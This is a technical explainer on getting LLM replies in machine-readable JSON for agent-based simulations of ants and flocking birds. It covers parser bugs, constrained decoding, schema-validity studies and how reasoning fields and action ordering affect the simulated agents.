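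The wording of the prompt affects whether the simulation can read the reply. The flock's first prompt asked for the result "in JSON format", and the simulation could not read most of the replies because GPT-4o wrote explanations and calculations before the JSON or alongside it. Changing the phrase to "in JSON format only" made the replies much more reliable.

Asking for JSON only does not work reliably on every model. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) put a schema in the prompt, asked for JSON only, and checked 3,997 replies from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The share that failed the check ranged from 3.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4o at 16.0 per cent. The most common fault, in 681 of 1,126 failures, was a Markdown fence, the three backticks that chatbots put around code. Haiku fenced all 475 of its first attempts.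 GPT-4o usually failed by returning the schema itself instead of a record that fitted it. Verma's schemas had length limits, text patterns and lists, so the ants' five short fields should cause fewer failures.

### Repairing the ants' replies

The parser in Jimenez Romero's ant code is a Python function of about 45 lines. It works on each reply in six steps:

1. Change every letter to lower case.
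2. Remove blank space at both ends and change every single quotation mark to a double one.
3. Change every underscore to a hyphen.
4. Discard everything before the first opening brace and everything after the first closing brace.
5. Load the remainder as JSON.
6. Look up the five keys and convert each value to lower-case text.

The first two steps are needed because the prompt requests a Python dictionary while the code reads JSON. Python capitalizes *True* and *False* and allows single quotation marks, but JSON permits neither. The third step catches keys such as "move_forward", and the fourth removes fences and any sentences around the record.

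If loading fails or a key is missing, NetLogo prints "Parser error". Otherwise it prints "Parser ok" and carries out the action.

| What the reply contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| *True*, single quotation marks or "Move_Forward" | Read correctly |
| A Markdown fence or a sentence around the record | Read correctly |
| An extra entry, "reason": "I don't smell food" | Rejected |
| "rotate": *None*, without quotation marks | Rejected |
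| "rotate": *null* | Accepted, no turn |
| A comma after the last entry | Rejected |
| The record nested inside another record | Rejected |
| No closing brace | Rejected |
| "rotate": "front" | Accepted, random turn |
| "rotate": *False* | Accepted, random turn |
| "move-forward": "yes" | Accepted, ant stays where it is |

Some of the rejections are side effects of the repairs. The apostrophe in "don't" becomes a double quotation mark, which ends the text early, so the parser loses five good entries because of an unneeded sixth. An apostrophe outside the braces does no harm, because the parser discards that text. *None* is legal in a Python dictionary, but lower-casing turns it into an unquoted *none*, which JSON does not recognise. JSON's *null* loads as Python's *None* and becomes the text "none" in the sixth step, which happens to have the right meaning. A comma after the last entry is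 also legal in Python but not in JSON.

Python's `ast.literal_eval` safely reads Python's own notation, so it would accept the apostrophe, the *None* and the final comma. It would reject JSON's lower-case *true*, so a robust parser could try both it and a JSON parser.

The errors in the last three rows of the table are more serious, because the simulation acts on an invalid reply. The parser checks that the five keys exist but doesn't check their values. NetLogo recognizes four values for "rotate": "none", "right", "left" and "180deg" (which the prompt never mentions). Any other value makes the ant turn at random. The model might plausibly reply "front", since the prompt uses that word for the direction of a scent, and an ant that should walk straight on would then turn at random. The log would still show "Parser ok". A few more lines of Python that compare each value with its permitted list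 would catch all three errors.

A repair can also uncover a second fault. When Amit Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced replies, only 48 per cent fitted the schema. Most of the others broke a length limit, which the original check had missed because it stopped at the fence.

### Searching the birds' replies

Jimenez Romero's bird parser makes the same changes to letters, quotation marks and underscores, but then searches the reply as plain text instead of loading it as JSON. It finds the key "new-heading" with its quotation marks and colon, skips those 14 characters, and keeps everything up to the next closing brace. NetLogo reads the remaining text as a number and sets the bird's heading to it.

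This method suits replies with long explanations, because apostrophes and stray punctuation in the rationale don't affect it. The sample bird reply that Jimenez-Romero and colleagues print has no quotation marks around its rationale and no comma after it. A JSON parser would reject that reply, but the search finds the key and recovers the heading, 146.

The search also rejects some valid JSON. If "new-heading" comes before "rationale", the text up to the brace includes the whole rationale, so NetLogo cannot read it as a number. A heading in quotation marks fails too, because NetLogo reads it as text.

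The worst cases are replies that the parser misreads and accepts. Python's `find` function returns −1 when it finds no match, and the code then uses −1 as a position in the text. Suppose a reply ends with "new-heading": 146 and the closing brace is missing. In Python, cutting a text at position −1 removes its last character, so 146 becomes 14. In the paper's example, a bird flying at 138 degrees should turn 8 degrees clockwise to 146. With the brace missing, it would turn 124 degrees counterclockwise to 14, and NetLogo would record "Parser ok" because 14 is a valid heading.

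A missing key causes a similar error. If GPT-4o writes {"heading": 146}, the search for the key returns −1, the parser adds 14 and skips the first 13 characters, and the bird gets a heading of 46. The ant parser also uses −1 as a position when a closing brace is missing, but it adds 1, which leaves an empty text that fails to load.

Missing braces are probably rare. They usually occur when a reply reaches its token limit, and most such replies would break off during the rationale, leaving prose that NetLogo rejects. A cut-off reply produces a false heading only if it ends between the number and the closing brace. The risk of a cut-off depends heavily on the limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Luv Verma, 2026) reports that, with Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2 per cent of answers, 512 tokens cut off 3.0 per cent and 1,024 tokens 0.2 per cent.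 The birds' limit is 800, and their rationales are also worked arithmetic, which may get longer as more neighbours come into range. OpenAI's interface reports whether a reply stopped at the limit, so the simplest protection is to discard those replies and load the rest as JSON.

### Enforcing the format while the model writes

A provider can also restrict the text as the model produces it. The simplest version, JSON mode, limits the reply to valid JSON but not to particular keys or values. With it, GPT-4o could no longer write Python's *True* or add a sentence before the JSON, but it could still return {"turn": "left"}.

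Schema enforcement also fixes the keys and values, by means of constrained decoding. Before the software draws each token, it works out the set *A* of tokens that could still lead to a reply that fits the schema. It then changes the score of every other token to minus infinity. As *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) sets out, the probabilities of the remaining tokens are rescaled to add up to one. With the scores *z* and temperature *T* introduced earlier, the probability of a token *k* in *A* becomes

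*q*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum now covers only the tokens *j* in *A*. The probability of any other token is zero.

Suppose the LLM has written "rotate" and an opening quotation mark, each possible value is a single token, and the temperature is 1. The scores here are invented.

| Next token | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
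| front | 3 | 62% | 0 |
| left | 2 | 23% | 61% |
| none | 1 | 8% | 22% |
| right | 0 | 3% | 8% |
| random | 0 | 3% | 8% |

The mask makes "front" impossible, so the reply will be valid. But the mask doesn't connect "front" with "none", the permitted word for going straight on. The probability of "front" goes to the permitted tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already had, and the ant will most likely turn left.

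Real tokens are often fragments of words, so the software has to track how far the reply has got. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) does this with a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. Once the text reads "ra", "random" is the only value left. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a token as permitted if it leads to a state from which the reply can still be completed. Willard and Louf work out the permitted tokens for every state in advance, so the software doesn't have to test the whole vocabulary at each step. JSON records can contain other records to any depth, so the software must also remember which brackets are open. *XGrammar* (2024) adds this memory, along with a store of precomputed masks.

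If the schema also fixes the key order and spacing, the ants' LLM can produce only 64 different replies, because four entries are yes-or-no and one has four possible values (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4).

An LLM masked one token at a time does not choose among valid replies in the same proportions as it would without the mask, which *Attention Meets Reachability* states as a general result. Suppose an ant has to turn, and the valid replies are "left" and "right". The LLM gives a probability of 0.4 to "left" and 0.6 to the token "r", which it would follow with "everse" 95 per cent of the time and "ight" 5 per cent. Without a mask, "left" has a probability of 0.40 and "right" 0.03. If the software discarded invalid replies and asked again, it would get "left" about 93 per cent of the time. The mask allows "r", because "right" begins with it, and then blocks "everse", so the LLM replies "right" 60 per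 cent of the time.

The guarantee also applies only to replies that finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking does not ensure that a reply ends or that its content is right. An ordinary mask does not track how many tokens remain, so a schema-enforced reply can still lose its closing brace at the token limit, and the bird parser would still turn 146 into 14. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a stricter mask that also blocks any token that would leave too little room to finish the reply.

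Masking adds little time with current software. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two engines on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and mostly slowed generation by less than 4 per cent. Outlines, which uses the finite-automaton method, took 2 to 5 seconds on average to prepare a schema and slowed four of the five models by 9 to 13 per cent. The preparation time hardly matters for the ants because their schema stays the same for all 10,000 calls in a run.

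### Tool calls

For a tool call, the modeller sends the LLM a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The LLM replies with a function name and a set of arguments, which the provider passes to the program separately from any ordinary text, so the program doesn't have to search the text for them. Unless a mask enforces the schema, the arguments can still be malformed or lack a key.

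Tool calls also require the model to decide whether to call a function, which one, and how many. If the ants had one function for moving, one for turning and one for dropping pheromone, a reply that called only the first could mean that the ant should drop no pheromone or that the LLM had omitted that call by mistake, and the program could not tell which. A single function with five required arguments, equivalent to the ants' present record, would make every choice explicit.

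Chavan saw an omission of this kind in a task that needed two calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, both with and without masking. The schema allowed this because it required only one call or more. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls with XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Models also call functions when they should not. Luv Verma tested three open models on requests for which no available function was suitable. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5 per cent of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 79.0 per cent and Mistral 7B in 46.0 per cent.

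According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), enforcing a JSON schema with a mask can stop a model from calling tools, because the mask can also block the special markers that begin a tool call. The set of functions can also change during a run, for example if an agent gains a new ability. *XGrammar* prepares its grammars in advance, while the later *XGrammar-2* (2026) handles grammars that arrive while the system is running.

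### How often replies fit the schema

Three studies from 2026 compared prompt-only and schema-enforced replies from small open models, which a modeller might run locally instead of paying for GPT-4o. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) used short puzzles in arithmetic, logic and object tracking. Chavan used 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt, and Luv Verma used function calls.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Valid when only asked | Valid when enforced | Study |
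|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (two sizes) and SmolLM2, combined | 0.5–1.7 | 61.5% | 100% | Ray |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 92.9% | 100% | Chavan |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 78.6% | 100% | Chavan |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 78.6% | 100% | Chavan |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 82.6% | 98.9% | Ray |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 92.9% | 100% | Chavan |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 100% | 100% | Chavan |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 100% | 100% | Luv Verma |
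| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 100% | 100% | Luv Verma |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 84.5% | 100% | Luv Verma |

Enforcement works almost perfectly at every size. The one figure below 100 per cent may reflect replies that ran out of tokens, because any reply that finishes under an exact mask must match the required format.

Without enforcement, larger models generally do better, but the model family and the task seem to matter as much as size. In Chavan's study, the smallest Qwen3 model beat both Llama 3.2 models, but the difference was only two tasks, since a score of 78.6 per cent means 11 tasks out of 14. A common fault was writing a number as text, such as putting the price 4.98 in quotation marks.

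The size of the schema also makes a large difference. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) contains 93,695 model replies collected from users of a web-scraping tool, mostly generated by GPT-4o-mini, and 96.5 per cent of them fitted their schema. The share fell from 98 to 20 per cent for schemas nested seven or more levels deep, and was about 65 per cent for those with at least 200 keys. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a financial schema with 369 fields, and none produced a valid reply.

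The ants' schema has five keys and no nesting, so it is very easy to follow. But a run makes about 10,000 calls, and a failure rate of 1 per cent would leave about 100 of them without a usable reply.

### Valid replies that are wrong

The paper's two sample replies show how independent the three properties are. The ant's reply is well-formed and valid but wrong, because it sends the ant straight on toward the stronger nest scent when the ant should be leaving the nest and turning at random. The bird's reply is malformed as printed, but its heading of 146 is exactly what the coded rules would give.

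However, the bird's reasoning contains a mistake. To stay close to the flock, a bird should turn toward its neighbour's position, here at a heading of about 172 degrees, but the rationale uses the neighbour's own heading, 248. The answer is the same because both headings are clockwise from the bird's and the turn is limited to 3 degrees. If the neighbour had been flying at 100 degrees, the coded rules would have given 136, and the same mistake would have given 130. Neither a schema nor a range check could distinguish these two headings.

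Such errors are much more common than format errors in capable models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of the values matched the reference answers. The scoring was strict, so "United States" would count as wrong where the reference had "American". In Luv Verma's test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B always produced valid function calls, but only about 55 per cent of the calls were right. Enforcing the schema did not change that figure.

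In some of these cases the program would carry out a harmful action without any warning. Ray describes a request for a 30-minute meeting that became a valid 180-minute calendar entry. The model made this mistake under an enforced schema, and enforcing a schema can affect how often the content is right.

A schema can prevent some wrong actions if the program writes a new one for each state. For an ant without food, the schema could allow only *False* for "drop-food". For the ant in the sample, it could allow only "random" for "rotate", which would have prevented half of the mistake. But the program would then be applying the foraging rules itself, leaving the LLM less to decide. For the ants, an easier check leaves the decisions with the LLM. The encoder can produce at most 144 different prompts, so a modeller can send each of them to the LLM before the first run and compare the replies with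 the rules.

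## What a structured reply costs in reasoning

GPT-4o has to work out distances, bearings and turns to choose a bird's heading, and the reply format determines whether it can write that work down. Jimenez-Romero and colleagues found this while revising the flock's prompt. In 2026, several researchers measured the same effect on mathematics, science and logic problems. None of them tested decisions in a simulation, so their figures are only a rough guide to what happens in a closed loop.

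### Five versions of the flocking prompt

The birds' prompt went through five versions. As with the ants, the researchers watched the simulation after each change and published descriptions instead of error counts. Each version kept most of the earlier wording, so readers cannot fully separate the effects of the changes.

The first version of the prompt named the three flocking principles, gave the maximum turns, and asked for the new heading "in JSON format". The simulation could not read most replies because GPT-4o wrote its reasoning around the JSON. The birds whose replies the simulation could read moved inconsistently, and no flock formed.

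Asking for "JSON format only" made the replies readable, and small clusters formed briefly. The researchers then compared GPT-4o's headings with those of the coded birds. Some were similar in number but often pointed in opposite directions, which suggested a confusion about coordinates. In NetLogo, as on a compass, 0 degrees is north and angles increase clockwise, whereas in school mathematics 0 degrees is east and angles increase counterclockwise. Suppose a bird is flying at 45 degrees and a neighbour due east of it has the same heading. On the compass the neighbour lies at 90 degrees, so a bird that may turn 3 degrees should turn right, toward it, to 48. In the mathematical convention the neighbour lies at 0, which leads to a heading of 42, and in NetLogo that is a left turn.

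The third version included an instruction for GPT-4o to follow the compass convention. Larger clusters formed, but some birds still flew off in seemingly random directions. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain its calculations and found that it got the heading right when it wrote out its reasoning first, but made errors when it gave only the number.

The fourth version therefore added a "rationale" key to the reply, ahead of "new-heading", and the flocking improved significantly. Most of the remaining errors occurred when a bird needed to make a small counterclockwise turn and turned the wrong way. The fifth version told GPT-4o to take the shortest path when aligning with its neighbours. The clusters became larger and more stable, and the researchers judged them comparable to those of the original model.

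The shortest turn from a heading *h* to a target *g* is

*d* = ((*g* − *h* + 180) mod 360) − 180,

where a positive result means clockwise. From 10 to 350 degrees it gives −20, a small turn to the left, whereas plain subtraction gives 340. A line of code does this without error, but the LLM has to do it in words for every bird on every tick.

The word "only" made the replies readable by removing GPT-4o's written reasoning. Two versions later, the "rationale" key brought that reasoning back, this time inside the JSON.

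### Why the rationale has to come first

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of keys, so a record means the same whether "new-heading" comes before or after "rationale". The order matters to the LLM, which writes from left to right and can base each token only on the text before it. Let *o* be the prompt, *w* the written working and *h* the heading. If the rationale comes first, the probability of the reply is

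*p*(*w* | *o*) × *p*(*h* | *o*, *w*).

If the heading comes first, it is

*p*(*h* | *o*) × *p*(*w* | *o*, *h*).

An LLM that writes its rationale before the agent's heading can calculate a distance, write it down and use it in the next step, and the heading then depends on all of that text. If the heading comes first, the LLM has to produce the number straight from the prompt. A rationale written afterwards uses just as many tokens but can only justify that number.

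The bird parser happens to protect the flock from this, because a reply with the heading first fails to parse. A JSON parser would accept either order, so a modeller who switches to one should also check the key order or use a schema that enforces it.

The ants' replies contain no rationale, and the 45-token limit leaves no room for one. GPT-4o first decides whether to move forward, before it has written anything about the ant's situation. The colony still forages well, probably because the encoder has already compared the scents and the system prompt gives a rule for almost every case.

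### Checking the sample rationale by hand

The sample rationale in Jimenez-Romero and colleagues' paper takes about 170 words to cover a single neighbour. The bird is flying at 138 degrees. The neighbour, at (0.53, −3.69), is almost directly south and flying at 248 degrees.

The rationale first calculates the distance correctly, √(0.53² + 3.69²) = 3.73. This is more than the minimum separation of 1.5, so the bird doesn't need to turn away. The alignment step is also correct, since 248 is 110 degrees clockwise from 138 and the limit of 5 degrees gives a heading of 143.

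The cohesion step contains the mistake noted earlier, in which GPT-4o uses the neighbour's own heading, 248, instead of the direction towards the neighbour. A point 0.53 east and 3.69 south has a compass bearing of 180 − arctan(0.53 / 3.69), or about 172 degrees. GPT-4o still gets the correct result, 146, by luck, because both angles are clockwise from 143 and the turn is limited to 3 degrees.

If the neighbour is instead at (3.69, 0.53), almost directly east, and nothing else changes, the distance is still 3.73, but the bearing is about 82 degrees, which is counterclockwise from 143. The correct heading is now 140. The same mistake still gives 146, so the bird turns away from the neighbour it should approach.

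If GPT-4o often makes this mistake, it would affect the flock systematically, because a cohesion turn based on the neighbours' headings is a second alignment turn. When the group is already flying in the same direction, that turn is close to zero, and nothing steers the bird toward the others. This could help explain why the LLM-steered birds stayed on the outskirts of flocks, though a single printed reply doesn't show how common the mistake was. The prompt's wording may be responsible, since it describes alignment as "average heading of neighbors" and cohesion as "average heading towards flockmates". A phrase such as "the direction from you to the average position of your neighbors" would be harder to misread.

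The rationale also made the mistake possible to find. A reply with only the number 146 would have matched the coded rule exactly.

### What the request for a format costs

When a provider enforces a schema, the prompt usually asks for a format and a mask blocks every token that would break it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the request and the mask separately. Ten models completed writing tasks and solved problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, replying in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The structured replies to the problems had a reasoning field followed by an answer field, much like the birds' record. A right answer counted even if its format was wrong.

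On the six open-weight models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant loss or gain in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they tested. In 36 of those 39, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format.

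Requesting a format seems to do harm by changing how much the model writes. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71 per cent of the comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong where the format shortened or lengthened the reply the most.

Among recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. GPT-5.4-nano had one severe failure, when a mask enforced XML. Its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Enforced JSON caused no such loss, which is a good reason for modellers to prefer JSON.

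A structured format can also help. In free text, Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16 per cent of the logic puzzles by guessing, without any reasoning. A required reasoning field prevented this.

### How much the schema asks for

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that how much a structured reply harms reasoning depends on how close the problem is to the limit of what the model can do. Fan tested four models on 100 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, with prompts that asked for increasingly elaborate JSON. The lightest schema had a single field for the answer. The heaviest took 1,774 characters to describe and had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. No mask enforced the schemas. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs except for Sonnet's score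 with the heaviest schema.

| Reply | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 56.3 | 59.0 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
| JSON, answer only | 17.0 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 91.7 |
| JSON, one reasoning field and an answer | 58.7 | 58.3 | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| JSON, structured steps | 54.3 | 47.1 | 86.0 | 93.7 |
| JSON, heavy schema | 42.3 | 36.3 | 55.3 | 93.0 |

GPT-4o, the model used in the ant and bird simulations, scored 17 per cent when the JSON had only an answer field and 59 per cent when it also had one reasoning field. The fourth version of the flock simulation also added a reasoning field. The answer-only format barely lowered the other models' scores, perhaps because they wrote out their working before the JSON.

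In Fan's main comparison, Haiku scored 88.7 per cent in free text and 52.5 with the heavy schema. When Fan asked for the same contents in ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7. The longer instructions therefore lowered the score by 8 points, and the JSON lowered it by another 28.

Most of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49 per cent of its heavy JSON replies were cut off. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so its loss had another cause. In a test by Luv Verma, the limit lowered the free-text score instead. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2 per cent on a benchmark where it normally scores about 92, because a hidden reasoning mode was on and its long output used up the tokens before the model reached an answer. Anyone comparing formats should therefore first check how many replies reached the limit.

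The errors also differed between models. Fan examined every answer that was right in free text but wrong with the heavy schema. Haiku mostly left out steps, while 12 of GPT-4o's 21 errors were in arithmetic, which the birds' prompt also requires it to do.

Forced function calls produced the worst result. GPT-4o-mini solved 60 per cent of the problems in free text, 51 per cent in JSON mode and 10 per cent when Fan forced it to call a function. A forced call contained only arguments, which left no place for reasoning. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini made one in only 8 of 100 replies. GPT-4o wrote text and made a call in 70 of 100 replies, and scored 57 per cent, about the same as in free text. For an agent that acts through function calls, the modeller can allow text before the call or make a reasoning field the first argument.

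Lee and colleagues' finding of no loss for Haiku is consistent with Fan's results, because they used a simple schema and Haiku did equally well with Fan's simple schemas. On easy school mathematics, the heavy JSON schema changed no model's score by more than 4 points. Fan also reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and considers this consistent with the small differences on easy problems.

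It is less certain that the strongest models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent on 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0 per cent in JSON, but that is a difference of seven problems and could be chance. Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test on Sonnet and got 60 and 63 per cent instead of 93. Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed the same, and Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Even so, anyone who uses the model while such a change is in effect loses accuracy by requiring a heavy schema.

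### Whether the mask does further harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask does no harm if the prompt asks for the same format that the mask enforces. Their proof takes the model's working as fixed and assumes that the schema permits the right answer. At each token of that answer, the mask divides the token's probability by *Z*, the total probability that the LLM gave to all the permitted tokens. For an answer of *n* tokens,

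*P*(right answer, with mask) = *P*(right answer, without mask) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

Since *Z* is never more than 1, the mask never makes the right answer less likely. In the invented example of the ant's "rotate" value, the permitted words together had 38 per cent of the probability, and the mask raised "left" from 23 to 61 per cent.

The proof covers only the answer. If the mask also applies to the reasoning, as it does when the rationale is part of the JSON, it can help or hurt, according to the paper. The proof also compares a single masked reply with a single unmasked one and counts an unreadable reply as wrong, whereas a simulation may be able to ask again, which works better. In the earlier example with "reverse" and "right", the mask kept the probability of "left" at 40 per cent, which is consistent with the proof, but asking again raised it to 93 per cent.

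Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt, masked replies were at least as accurate as unmasked ones. On school mathematics in JSON, masking raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 0 to 86.7 per cent, because hardly any of its unmasked replies were readable. Schemas that also restricted the answer helped more consistently than those that fixed only the format. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, allowing only four-letter answers raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 per cent.

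A program could restrict the birds' answers in the same way. When no neighbour is too close, alignment and cohesion together can turn a bird by at most 8 degrees, so the schema could permit only headings within 8 degrees of the current one. If the program applied the same limit again after parsing, it would reject the heading of 14 that the parser produces when 146 is cut off. It would still accept a wrong heading within the limit, such as 146 where the right answer is 140.

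The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is largely about scoring. Without a mask, 55.7 per cent of their structured replies were in a valid format, and 57.3 per cent had the right answer in some form. With a mask, 92.2 per cent were valid and 55.7 per cent were right. If right answers were equally common in valid and invalid replies, about 32 per cent of the unmasked replies were both valid and right, compared with 51 per cent of the masked ones. The mask therefore brings a small loss if a person or a second program can recover the answer, and a large gain if an unreadable reply counts as a failure. A simulation with a strict parser treats unreadable replies as failures, though repairs like those in the ant simulation recover some of the answers.

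Both studies found that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in free text. In the test with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0 per cent when it reasoned inside JSON with a mask, and 71.0 per cent when it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON. The gaps for SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B were also more than 50 points. For the other seven models the gap was at most 13 points, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON.

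Luv Verma's results are harder to reconcile with the others. Three models solved 200 school mathematics problems, with these percentages of right answers:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Here, requesting the format did little harm or even helped, but the mask lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse on the same benchmark with a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, which a mask raised from 42.1 to 71.8 per cent in JSON. Strict scoring accounts for at least part of their gain but cannot explain Verma's loss, which probably depends on how much room the schema left for working and how the mask changed the text before the answer. The size of the mask's effect on small models will remain an open question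 until someone runs both schemas on the same model.

Ray reports an even sharper case in the task closest to a simulation's actions, where Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its replies fitted the schema whether or not a mask enforced it, but 91.5 per cent of the entries were right without the mask and only 48.0 per cent with it. Of the 104 wrong entries under the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong.

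A mask changes the reply only if it blocks something the model would have written, so Ray's must have blocked something, unless the prompts or the software also differed. It may have fixed the order of the keys or the spacing, which an ordinary validity check ignores. A model that prefers another key order would then have to write each value in an unfamiliar place. It therefore makes sense to list the keys in the prompt in the same order as in the schema.

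### Reasoning first, and what it costs per tick

These studies disagree about the mask, but they mostly support the same design, in which the model reasons first and then writes the result in the required format. Fan told models to think in free text and then convert the solution to JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54.3 to 82.0 per cent, compared with 89.0 in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4 to 56.7, compared with 59.6. In Ray's small test of four models, 26.8 per cent of answers were right with an answer-only schema, 36.5 per cent with a rationale in the schema, and 40.7 per cent when the model solved the problem before a separate step formatted the answer.

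Lee and colleagues compared two ways of separating reasoning from formatting on the open-weight models. Using a second call to reformat a free answer improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2, while hidden reasoning before a structured reply improved 43 and worsened 11. The second call is safer, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes every agent wait for another reply. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely and then adds a JSON record of fewer than 15 tokens to the same reply.

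The birds' parser could already read an explanation followed by JSON, because it searches the text for the key "new-heading" and ignores whatever comes before it. Replies in this format made the first version of the flock's prompt unusable, but here the format would be intended. For GPT-4o the benefit over the present "rationale" key is probably small, since one reasoning field did not hurt its performance in Fan's test. A small open model might gain more.

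Generating the reasoning takes most of the extra time. The sample rationale probably takes about 250 tokens, compared with about 10 for a record with only the heading. With five LLM-steered birds, that is 1,250 tokens per tick instead of 50. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, and with the simulation waiting for each bird in turn, a tick takes 25 seconds instead of 1. A run of 800 ticks then takes about five and a half hours instead of 13 minutes, before any network delays. More neighbours may also make the arithmetic in the rationale longer. The mask adds little time by comparison. Verma measured generation that was 1.05 to 1.27 times slower with JSON enforced.

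A modeller can also avoid the need for long reasoning by moving the arithmetic into the encoder, as the fifth version of the ants' prompt did with the scent comparisons. If the birds' prompt gave the direction of the flock's centre and the shortest turn for each principle, GPT-4o would have little left to calculate, and a short reply might be enough. But the flock simulation would then test little of GPT-4o's own knowledge.

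## Executing the actions: order, limits and failed replies

Parsing a reply gives the simulation a few values, such as "move forward" and "turn left", but doesn't change the simulated world. The modeller's code must then carry out the actions in some order, refuse those the world doesn't permit, and fit them in among the actions of other agents. It also needs a fallback for when no usable reply arrives. The LLM usually isn't told about any of this, even though it affects what a reply achieves.

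### The order of an ant's actions

In the ant code by Jimenez Romero, NetLogo goes through the five entries of a reply in a fixed order.

| Step | Action | Condition | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up food | There is food on the patch and the ant isn't carrying any | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Move forward | The edge of the world isn't in the way | The ant turns around without moving |
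| 3 | Rotate | None | – |
| 4 | Drop pheromone | None | – |
| 5 | Drop food | The ant is carrying food and is on a nest patch | Nothing happens |

The prompt doesn't include this order. It describes the ant's surroundings before the reply, and picking up food is the only action sure to happen at that position. If the reply also moves the ant forward, any turn, pheromone drop or food drop happens one step further on.

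Suppose an ant with food is on the eastern edge of the nest, facing east. A patch belongs to the nest if its centre is less than 5 units from the centre of the world, so the fourth patch to the east is in the nest and the fifth is not. Given a prompt that the ant is at the nest and carrying food, GPT-4o sensibly replies that it should move forward and drop the food. At a speed of one patch per tick, NetLogo moves the ant to the fifth patch before checking whether it is in the nest, so the ant keeps its food.

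At the next prompt, the ant is on the fifth patch facing due east, where it meets the nest-scent tie described earlier. If it obeys the resulting "Front", it carries its food away from the nest. This should be uncommon, because most ants with food enter the nest facing its centre and are still inside after one more step.

Pheromone is misplaced in the same way. According to the system prompt, the ants should release pheromone on the food source, but an LLM-steered ant that picks up food, moves forward and drops pheromone in one reply marks the next patch. If the ant has walked straight out from the nest, that patch is on the far side of the food patch. The coded ants don't mark the food patch either, but they turn around when they pick up food, take a step, and drop their first pheromone on the following tick, so their first mark is on the way home. The food piles are several patches wide,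 so the difference matters mainly at their edges.

The order of moving and turning has a larger effect, because the coded ants turn first and then step. Suppose an ant faces north, the strongest pheromone is on the patch to its north-west, and ants turn 45 degrees and step one patch at a time. A coded ant turns left and steps onto the pheromone. An LLM-steered ant gets the word "Left", and if GPT-4o replies "move forward" and "rotate left", the ant steps north and only then turns. The pheromone is now due west, so the next prompt contains "Left" again. After three such replies the ant has walked around the patch without stepping on it, and none of its three readings reaches the patch any more. An ant on a long trail is less likely to lose the pheromone, but it still responds one step late.

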